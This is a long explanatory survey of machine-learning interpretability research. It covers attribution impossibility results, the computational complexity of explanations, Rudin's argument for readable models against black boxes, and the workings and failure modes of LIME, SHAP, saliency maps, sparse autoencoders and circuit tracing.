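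The theorem does not apply to every explanation. All the common methods are correct for linear models, and the gradient, which is the slope of the model at x, is reliable for small enough changes. A user can also change the input and run the model again. If a 5% change in one variable can move the output by more than 1%, five runs at random values will detect this about 92% of the time, provided the model is smooth enough. When ten variables change together, detecting the effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the goals of interpretability are "not impossible to achieve", but that researchers should first define exactly what they want to know.

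In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a more recent theorem about ranking variables by importance. When variables are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of variables in order. The proof, which they checked by computer, is again short. Correlated variables, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, can stand in for each other, so two equally good models may rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking faithful to both models must change between them, and a stable one is wrong about at least one of them unless it ranks the two variables as tied.

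Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models, which makes the ranking stable and shows near-equal variables as ties. Averaging is a good way to learn which variables matter in the data, but it is less suitable for explaining a decision to an applicant, because a single model made that decision and may have relied on income much more than the retrained models do on average. Even when the ranking changes with retraining, each version may accurately describe the model it was computed from.

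### The cost of answering questions

Some explanations exist but take too long to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. In their hypothetical example, a journal's software rejects a paper. The author might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted, or for a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts that leads to rejection whatever else the paper contains, such as having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The author could also ask what share of papers with certain properties the software accepts.

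The answers take very different amounts of work for different models, all of which have yes/no inputs here:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the decision | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given reason is sufficient | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
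| Number of matching inputs accepted | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is usually manageable. For the other entries, every known method can quickly become impractical as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe no method avoids this. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

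A linear classifier is easy to explain because each input contributes to its decision independently. With binary inputs, the smallest change that reverses a decision can be found by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support it and flipping them in that order until the decision changes. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so no such ranking works in general. Checking whether ten input values guarantee a decision, whatever the other thirty are, may require trying about a billion combinations.

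These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks. Whether trees or linear classifiers are easier to explain depends on the question, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree, a standard example of a model that is interpretable by design. Barceló and colleagues also show that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones, such as 36-layer networks compared with 6-layer ones. This result depends on an unproven assumption about complexity classes and on limits to the precision of the networks' parameters. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) studies the same kinds of questions for models that add up separate functions of their inputs, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies them for groups of models that decide together.

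As Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, their analysis covers the worst case and gives little information about how hard typical models are to explain. An approximate answer can also take much less computation than an exact one. Running any model on 10,000 random papers with the given properties estimates the share it accepts to within about one percentage point. The analysis also leaves out the reader, who may find an answer hard to follow even when a computer can produce it quickly.

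### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) makes the boldest argument that the limits on explanation are permanent. Cheng starts by assuming that a language model has been fully explained, meaning that a set of human-readable rules describes its behavior on every input. Such a set is equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so the rules cannot describe everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption. Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules cannot capture.

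The argument is weakest where it equates readable rules with expert systems. The rule sets people wrote by hand were weaker than today's models, but that doesn't mean every possible set of readable rules must be. Researchers might extract rules from a trained network that no specialist could have stated in an interview, and far more of them than any team in the 1980s could have written.

To close this gap, Cheng also argues that language cannot express skilled knowledge even in principle, because language is made of separate symbols and skilled knowledge consists of many continuous quantities that all depend on one another. A cook, for example, adjusts the angle of the knife to the joint, the blade and the force of the cut. But the ideal gas law expresses a relationship among interdependent continuous quantities in a few symbols. A language model also runs on a digital computer, so its parameters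 already describe it completely in separate symbols. Nobody can understand the model by reading them, but that is a problem of length and organization, and Cheng's argument does not show that it is insoluble.

Cheng also doubts that language models could explain themselves, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem as proof that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself. The theorem limits which statements such a system can prove, but it does not prevent self-description. Programmers have long written programs that print their own complete source code, for example.

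Even if no set of readable rules could capture everything a language model does, it would not follow that the part the rules miss is exactly the valuable part. Long multiplication is valuable, and schoolchildren learn explicit rules for it, while a model's odd mistakes may be very hard to describe and have no value. Cheng still recommends interpretability research, but to reduce the most dangerous blind spots rather than to explain a model completely.

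## Experiments with predictive models for tables and images

One way to avoid explaining a complex model is to use a simpler one. Researchers can check whether this reduces accuracy by training both on the same data. When only a black box is accurate enough, they can test whether post-hoc explanations describe it correctly. Most of these experiments have used images or tabular data such as loan records.

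### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests. She writes that neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models once analysts have prepared such data well. In her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

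Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and
- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

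It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of true and false positives on the Broward County data. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries will contain at least one error 73% of the time.

COMPAS is a weak test of whether accuracy requires complexity, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate, but it doesn't settle the question for neural networks. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. The organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, which won a prize, and she reports that readable models performed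 as well as the black boxes.

She also objects that DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability is drawn as if there were a single fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at the results, correct the data and retrain the model. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Reading the models exposed false assumptions and errors in the data, and fixing these improved accuracy significantly.

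Readable models can take more work to find. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data. Rudin acknowledges that many organizations also lack analysts trained to build such models.

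### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for why accurate, readable models should be common starts from the Rashomon set, the many different models that fit the data about equally well. If L(f) is a model's loss and ε is a small tolerance, the set is

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(best model) + ε }

The Rashomon set, the group of models that predict about equally well on a dataset, is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set may be large because a finite dataset is not enough to identify one model as correct. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably contains a model simple enough for people to understand. Her indirect evidence is that random forests, neural networks and other methods often score about the same on a dataset although they work very differently.

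If a complex model scores 85% on a test of 1,000 cases, its true accuracy could be about two percentage points higher or lower, so a simple model that scores 84% may be just as good.

Under Rudin's argument, readable models are likely but not guaranteed. Even a large Rashomon set could contain only complicated models. If one complicated model is much more accurate than every simple one, the set contains no simple models. This suggests that the argument should work best where outcomes are hard to predict, as with future arrests, and worst where near-perfect prediction is possible, as with recognizing objects in photographs.

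A large Rashomon set also makes it harder to draw conclusions about the world from a readable model. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives the example of models that forecast demand for shared bicycles. Several are about equally accurate, but their plots of what drives demand look quite different. Each plot faithfully describes its own model, but the data do not show which is right about cyclists.

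### How much accuracy readable models give up

Much of the recent work on readable models for tables uses generalized additive models, or GAMs. A GAM computes a separate score for each variable and adds the scores up:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each f is a curve that people can plot, such as one showing how risk changes with age. *DNAMite* (2024) counts a model as "glass-box" if a collection of simple plots describes it completely, and GAMs meet that test. Some GAMs add terms for pairs of variables, such as age and blood pressure. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a modern GAM that learns its curves by combining many small models.

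These experiments usually compare against boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. People can read one small tree but not hundreds added together.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared three black-box methods with four readable ones, none of them GAMs, on two public datasets. The tasks were to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail and which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. Bell and colleagues assumed that officials could tutor only a quarter of the students and inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision among the quarter of cases each model ranked highest.

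| | Best black box | Best readable model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Houses: accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Students: precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Houses: precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The difference in overall accuracy is about one percentage point. The black box is clearly better for a tax office that can inspect only some of the houses, because 85 of every 100 houses it flags meet the price threshold, compared with 78 for the best readable model. Whether there is a trade-off can therefore depend on the measure of performance, even for the same models and data. In a survey, people predicted the outputs of the readable models no better than those of the black boxes, so a readable structure did not automatically help users.

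Two datasets are too few for a general conclusion. TabArena, a public benchmark, compares methods on 51 tables. It rates them with the Elo system, best known from chess, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten comparisons for every one lost. TabArena also reports "improvability", which is how much lower the best method's error is than the given method's, as a percentage averaged over the tables. These are some of the scores from October 2026, as reproduced in *TabAbax* (2026):

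| Method | Kind of model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| RealMLP, tuned | Neural network | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned | GAM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM, default settings | Boosted trees | 1,184 | 21.3% |
| Linear, tuned | Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

Every tuned entry in this table combines several versions of the model, which makes the model harder to interpret. A single tuned EBM scored 1,220, so combining versions makes little difference to the score here.

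By the Elo formula, tuned boosted trees should beat the tuned EBM on about 71% of tables, but by a small margin. If the averages described one typical table, the trees' error would be about 4% lower than the EBM's. For example, if the EBM had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one) of 0.900, the trees would have 0.904. With default settings, LightGBM did slightly worse than the tuned EBM, but CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, scored 1,361, clearly ahead of the tuned EBM.

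Kumo-Tabular, the foundation model at the top, has a much larger lead over the EBM. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, they predict the rest without further training. By the same rough calculation, Kumo-Tabular's error is 17% lower than the EBM's, which would mean an AUC of 0.917 if the EBM's were 0.900.

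This lead is recent. In a ranking from *TabArena* (2025), RealMLP came first and LightGBM third, both ahead of the foundation models of the time. RealMLP's error is only about 7% lower than the EBM's on the 2026 scores. *TabTune* (November 2025) put the foundation models' typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. People therefore now give up more accuracy when they choose a readable model for a table, and Rudin's claim that this loss is often negligible was easier to defend in 2018.

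Readable models have improved too. *BAM* (2026) describes models built from tightly constrained functions of two variables that are simpler than standard GAMs and match them in accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites GAMformer, a foundation model that reads a table and outputs the curves of a GAM in a single pass. How GAMformer arrives at the curves is hard to follow, but people can inspect the curves before using them.

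Readable models can also lose performance mostly on a few hard cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The system settles 93.5% of cases with readable rules, and its average decision cost is 9.1% higher than that of a boosted-tree model. About two-thirds of the increase comes from a difficult group that makes up 14.2% of the cases. A hospital could use the rules for most kidneys and review that group more closely, although the boosted-tree model also does worse on those cases.

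Babic and Cohen (2023), writing about law and medicine, accept that a readable model will sometimes be less accurate. They think institutions should face that choice openly instead of relying on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". Rudin proposes requiring any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would show how much accuracy is lost in each case. This would be useful whoever is right about the trade-off in general, because the loss varies so much from one tabular dataset to another.

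### Images and text

The case for black boxes is much stronger for images and text than for tables. *FlagGAM* (2026) notes that deep learning transformed images, text and speech but has a less consistent advantage on tables. A likely reason is that a table's columns are already meaningful, whereas a single pixel is not. A curve showing how one pixel's brightness affects the chance that a photograph contains a sparrow would help neither prediction nor understanding. The model has to build its own useful quantities from the pixels, and people find those quantities hard to interpret.

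Rudin thinks even image models can be partly readable without losing accuracy. She describes a neural network for identifying birds that has an extra layer of prototypes. These are parts of training images that the network picks out as typical of a species, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network measures how similar its parts are to each prototype, adds up the similarities for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. These comparisons are the last step of the computation, so an explanation that lists them is faithful. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were based on, though harder to train.

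However, this design makes only the last step readable, because a deep network still measures the similarity. People can see that it matched one bird's throat to another's, but they can't tell whether it compared the color, the texture or something nobody would notice.

### What a readable pneumonia model exposed

One of the main benefits of readable models is that people can find mistakes in them, which accuracy scores do not capture. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the best-known case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). It involves models that predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that hospitals can treat low-risk patients at home. In a 1990s project, a rule-based model had learned that asthma lowers these patients' risk of death.

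The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, often in intensive care, so more of them survived. But if a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, it would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

A neural network was more accurate than the readable models in that project, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM with terms for pairs of variables. It was about as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with, and its plots showed the asthma effect along with similar ones, such as a lower risk for patients with heart disease. Since asthma had its own term, experts could correct or delete that term.

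Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, cite the case as a warning about black boxes, although the readable models made the same mistake, where people could see it. A normal accuracy test could not have revealed the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same special care. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a model can be accurate on data like its training data and inaccurate once someone intervenes. Using a model to decide who goes home is an intervention of this kind.

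### How LIME and SHAP produce an attribution

When a black box has a real advantage, people who want explanations usually turn to post-hoc methods. The most popular ones for tables are LIME and SHAP, which give each variable a score for its contribution to one prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a typical SHAP result in which the average patient's risk is 10%, one patient's is 15%, and her scores are +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for medications.

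A made-up lending model shows where such numbers come from. It predicts the risk of default from two facts about an applicant:

| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 4% | 12% |
| High debt | 8% | 40% |

Suppose all four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average risk is 16%. An applicant with high debt and missed payments has a risk of 40%, and SHAP divides the 24-point difference between those two facts. It starts from the average and fills in her details one at a time.

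- If debt comes first, the average risk among people with high debt is 24%, so debt gets 8 points. Adding the missed payments raises the risk from 24% to 40%, so they get 16.
- If the missed payments come first, the average risk among people who have them is 26%, so they get 10 points. Debt then gets the remaining 14.

SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives 11 points to debt and 13 to missed payments. For any number of variables, the score of variable j is

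φ_j = average over all orders of (prediction with j filled in − prediction just before)

Ten variables can come in more than 3.6 million orders, so software uses shortcuts or samples of them.

LIME works with altered copies of this applicant and gives more weight to the ones that resemble her most. Suppose each change halves a copy's weight. The unaltered applicant has a weight of 1, the two copies with one change have ½ each, and the copy with both changes has ¼. LIME then finds the weighted sum that best fits the model's outputs:

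risk ≈ −6.7% + 20% × (high debt) + 24% × (missed payments)

For this applicant the formula gives about 37%, close to the true 40%. For someone with neither problem it gives −7%, which is impossible, so the formula is only a local approximation. The scores also depend on how fast the weights fall. If all the copies had equal weight, debt would score 16 and missed payments 20. If copies with two changes had almost no weight, the scores would be about 28 and 32.

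Debt therefore scores 11 with SHAP and anywhere from 16 to 28 with LIME, although neither method is wrong. SHAP compares the applicant with the average, while LIME estimates the effect of changing something about her. Neither pair of scores shows that the combination of debt and missed payments is what makes her risky. Debt alone adds 4 points to the lowest risk and missed payments alone add 8, so her risk would be 16% if the two effects simply added up.

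### How attributions disagree and mislead

Such disagreement is common in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared popular explanation methods on tables, text and images. The methods often differed on which variables mattered most, and even on whether a variable raised or lowered a prediction. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to resolve these conflicts and often relied on personal preference. The loan example suggests that some conflicts arise because the methods measure different things, but a user who doesn't know this cannot tell which score to act on.

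In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) found the same with text in a small test. The test used three methods to explain a model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful", a method based on the network's attention weights often highlighted punctuation, and SHAP's scores varied between runs. Kancharla judged the results mostly by eye, and highlighting the words people expect does not prove that a method is faithful to the model.

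An explanation can even include a variable that the model doesn't use. In Rudin's example, the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS does not appear to depend on them linearly, so a linear approximation can attribute a nonlinear effect of age to race. Whether or not COMPAS treats people fairly, the approximation could not show which variables COMPAS used.

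A developer who wants to hide what a model does can exploit the way LIME and SHAP work. Both run the model on artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that the developer can train a detector to recognize these inputs. The finished system discriminates by race when the detector classifies an applicant as real and otherwise uses a harmless variable. LIME and SHAP mostly test the harmless behavior, so their explanations often don't show race as the main reason, even though it decides every real case.

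The attack requires a model deliberately designed to deceive, so it doesn't show that LIME and SHAP usually mislead people about other models. It matters most for audits, where a company may have a motive to cheat. An auditor who can also test the system on real records, changing only the applicant's race, has a better chance of detecting the deception.

### Saliency maps

For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced a classifier. The simplest kind computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Rudin shows maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, in which the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute" because both highlight the dog. The maps show which pixels the network relied on, but not how it used them. If a researcher shows only the map for the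 correct label, viewers may think they understand much more than they do.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a trained network and replaced its parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, which destroyed what it had learned. A saliency map that describes the network's learned behavior should then change completely. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, then a popular method, hardly did. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which a program could do without any information about the network.

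A method that fails this test cannot explain what a network has learned. Passing is a weak requirement, since it shows only that the map depends on the network's parameters. The husky maps could pass and still not explain why the network classified the image as "husky" instead of "flute".

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

A newer test checks whether an explanation contains enough information to reproduce the model's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, apply LIME or SHAP to many training cases and average each variable's scores over cases with similar values, which gives one curve per variable. They add up the curves and compare the sum with the model's outputs on new cases. Because they don't fit the curves to those outputs, a good match has to come from the explanation.

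Selbæk and Hammer tested this on 13 real datasets with four kinds of black-box model, along with an older method, partial dependence plots. A partial dependence plot sets one variable to the same value for everyone and shows the average prediction. In the lending example, it would show 24% for high debt and 8% for low debt. They prove that when the variables are independent, adding up these curves gives the best summary that treats each variable separately. When variables depended on one another, as they did in much of the real data, SHAP did best. The right method therefore depends on the data, so the usual practice of choosing one method for everything is a mistake.

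The test also revealed faults in existing measures of explanation quality. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose, for instance by shuffling each curve so that it attached the right effects to the wrong values. A measure called infidelity failed to detect the shuffling. Two others, which favor explanations that concentrate on a few variables, gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones. Studies that relied on these measures alone are therefore weak evidence that a method is trustworthy.

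Even a perfect score would leave something out, because curves for single variables cannot show how variables combine. The share of a model's variation that they can capture when variables are independent is

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the summed curves) / (variance of the model's outputs)

For the lending model this is 82%, and the missing 18% comes from the extra risk of having both problems at once. Selbæk and Hammer point out that explaining a black box with such curves loses the same information as fitting an additive model. This strengthens Rudin's argument in one respect. An organization may still prefer the black box for its accuracy, but if it explains decisions one variable at a time, it leaves out the combinations that may be the source of that accuracy.

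### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Post-hoc explanations have been most convincing for finding faults. In 2018, Zech and colleagues described a classifier for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images. The word refers to the type of X-ray machine and is not a sign of disease. Rudin, though a critic of post-hoc explanation, grants that explaining a black box can reveal such a problem.

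In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used explanations to examine models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. The models did well on X-rays from the sources they had trained on and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the images instead of the lungs. The researchers also trained networks to alter an X-ray until it looked positive or negative to the classifier, and these networks changed the markers too. When the researchers edited such features directly, the classifiers' outputs changed.

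The failure at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the explanations helped identify what it was. A developer who knows that a classifier relies on text markers can remove them and retrain it. The saliency maps did not have to be complete or perfectly faithful to be useful here, because the researchers treated them as clues and tested them by experiment. A loan applicant or a patient who receives an attribution usually has no way to test it.

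## Experiments on neurons, features and circuits in larger models

Researchers can test the pace claim on neural networks by explaining models of different sizes and ages and seeing whether the larger or newer ones are harder to explain. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts and what they compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps: splitting the network into simpler parts, working out what each part does, and checking the answer. Researchers still disagree about the first step.

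### Neurons in larger models

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. In a language model, they are the units inside each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block that processes each token separately. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from its inputs. Some neurons in image models clearly detect one thing, such as a curve. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A famous example, in a 2014 image classifier called InceptionV1 or GoogLeNet, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, have the same problem.

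Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel measured how well people could interpret individual units in vision models in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that hardly activated it, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Across more than 120,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

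Vision models had improved greatly, but their units had become no easier to interpret, as measured by this test. The test is lenient, because a person who has seen examples of both cats and cars can choose the right image for the cat-and-car neuron without knowing why it responds to both.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the explanation of neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then used only the description to guess the neuron's activations on other passages. Each description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Descriptions scored at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or about a third of one percent. Average scores fell as the explained models got larger.

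This is the most direct early evidence for the pace claim, but a low score can have several causes. GPT-4 may have described the neuron badly, or predicted its activations badly from a good description. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that many neurons do not correspond to any concept people have, which would also lower the score.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The two terms are easy to confuse, as the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause.

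Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the two activations are 1 and 0. A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the products. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. If the layer treats negative results as zero, it correctly finds only A. If A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the check gives 0.5 for each feature, half its true strength. The arrangement therefore works well if the features rarely occur together.

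Larger networks have far more room for superposition because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, while only n directions can be exactly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers led by Anthropic researchers, showed superposition arising in very small networks. Its authors knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration.

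If large models work this way, studying neurons one at a time is the wrong approach. In the example, the second neuron goes up for B and down for C, so nobody could identify three features from it alone. Researchers would first have to find the directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find them. Given a model's activations x, an autoencoder computes a strength for each feature on its list and then a reconstruction:

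f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Here f is the list of strengths, x̂ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |f_i|

The first term punishes inaccurate reconstructions. The second punishes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

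The penalty favors short descriptions, which are easier to read, but it also distorts them. If every direction has length 1, a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder reports a strength of 0.9. The penalty can also produce features that the model doesn't use. When A and B occur together in the earlier example, reporting both adds 2λ to the loss. A single extra feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction but adds only λ, so training favors learning "A and B" as a separate feature if the autoencoder has room on its list.

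Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first demonstrated the method convincingly in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), also on Transformer Circuits Thread. They split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret. However, readable features are weaker evidence than they seem, because autoencoders trained on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing, can also score well on common measures of quality.

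### What the reconstruction leaves out

A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), training an autoencoder with 16 million features. Instead of using the penalty, they kept only the k largest strengths for each token, which avoids the underestimates described above. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also found that larger language models needed autoencoders with more features to reach the same reconstruction error.

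Other autoencoders of the time did no better. In a series of forum comments, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders into a model usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers would require several autoencoders, which could reduce performance further.

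Published scores often made the drop in performance caused by using a reconstruction look small. A common score compares replacing the activations with the reconstruction to deleting them. If deletion raises a model's prediction loss from 2 to 12 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.5, the reconstruction is scored as recovering 95% of the damage, although a rise from 2 to 2.5 may undo most of what made the model good.

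The problem gets worse as models improve, because the differences in loss between good models are small. On OpenAI's test, GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. A reconstruction that added that much to GPT-4's loss would erase this difference, and the features might describe mainly what GPT-3.5 could already do. Reconstructions therefore have to become more accurate to explain what is new in each generation.

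### Simple methods that did better

In 2025 several groups compared autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, for which a poor reconstruction might still be useful. The autoencoders often performed worse.

Wu, Arora and colleagues used their benchmark AxBench to compare methods for steering a model and for detecting concepts in its activations. On two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best. For detection, autoencoders did worse than methods as simple as subtracting the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

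In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary linear probes, the standard method, on 113 datasets. A linear probe learns from labeled examples to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of activations. The tests included conditions in which readable features ought to help, such as few examples or wrong labels, but the researchers found no consistent advantage. Notes for an episode of the podcast Latent Space report similar trouble in commercial use, where autoencoder features sometimes did worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information.

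These results partly reflect the choice of tasks. The average-difference method and the probe need examples of what they are looking for. An autoencoder doesn't, so it could still be the better tool for finding a problem nobody has thought of. But its supporters had also promised a cleaner description of what the model represents, and if the features were the model's real units, using them should have helped with detection. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems, as Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

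### Circuit tracing

Even a perfect list of features would not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing tries to show this for one prompt at a time. Researchers at Anthropic presented the method in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, both from 2025. It works as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made of sparse features. Unlike an autoencoder, which rebuilds its own input, the substitute learns to predict what the blocks would output.
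2. Run the model on the prompt and add the substitute's errors back in as separate terms, so that the result matches the original model exactly. Keep the attention patterns fixed.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions are simple products of strengths and weights.
4. Remove the weak connections and group similar features, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.
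5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

One diagram concerned a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, since a model that had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer in this way.

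The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured only part of the computation. The error terms added in the second step are unexplained by definition, and because the attention patterns are held fixed, the diagrams don't show why the model attended to one word instead of another. The researchers also chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so a quarter can't be taken as the share of the model's behavior that the method explains.

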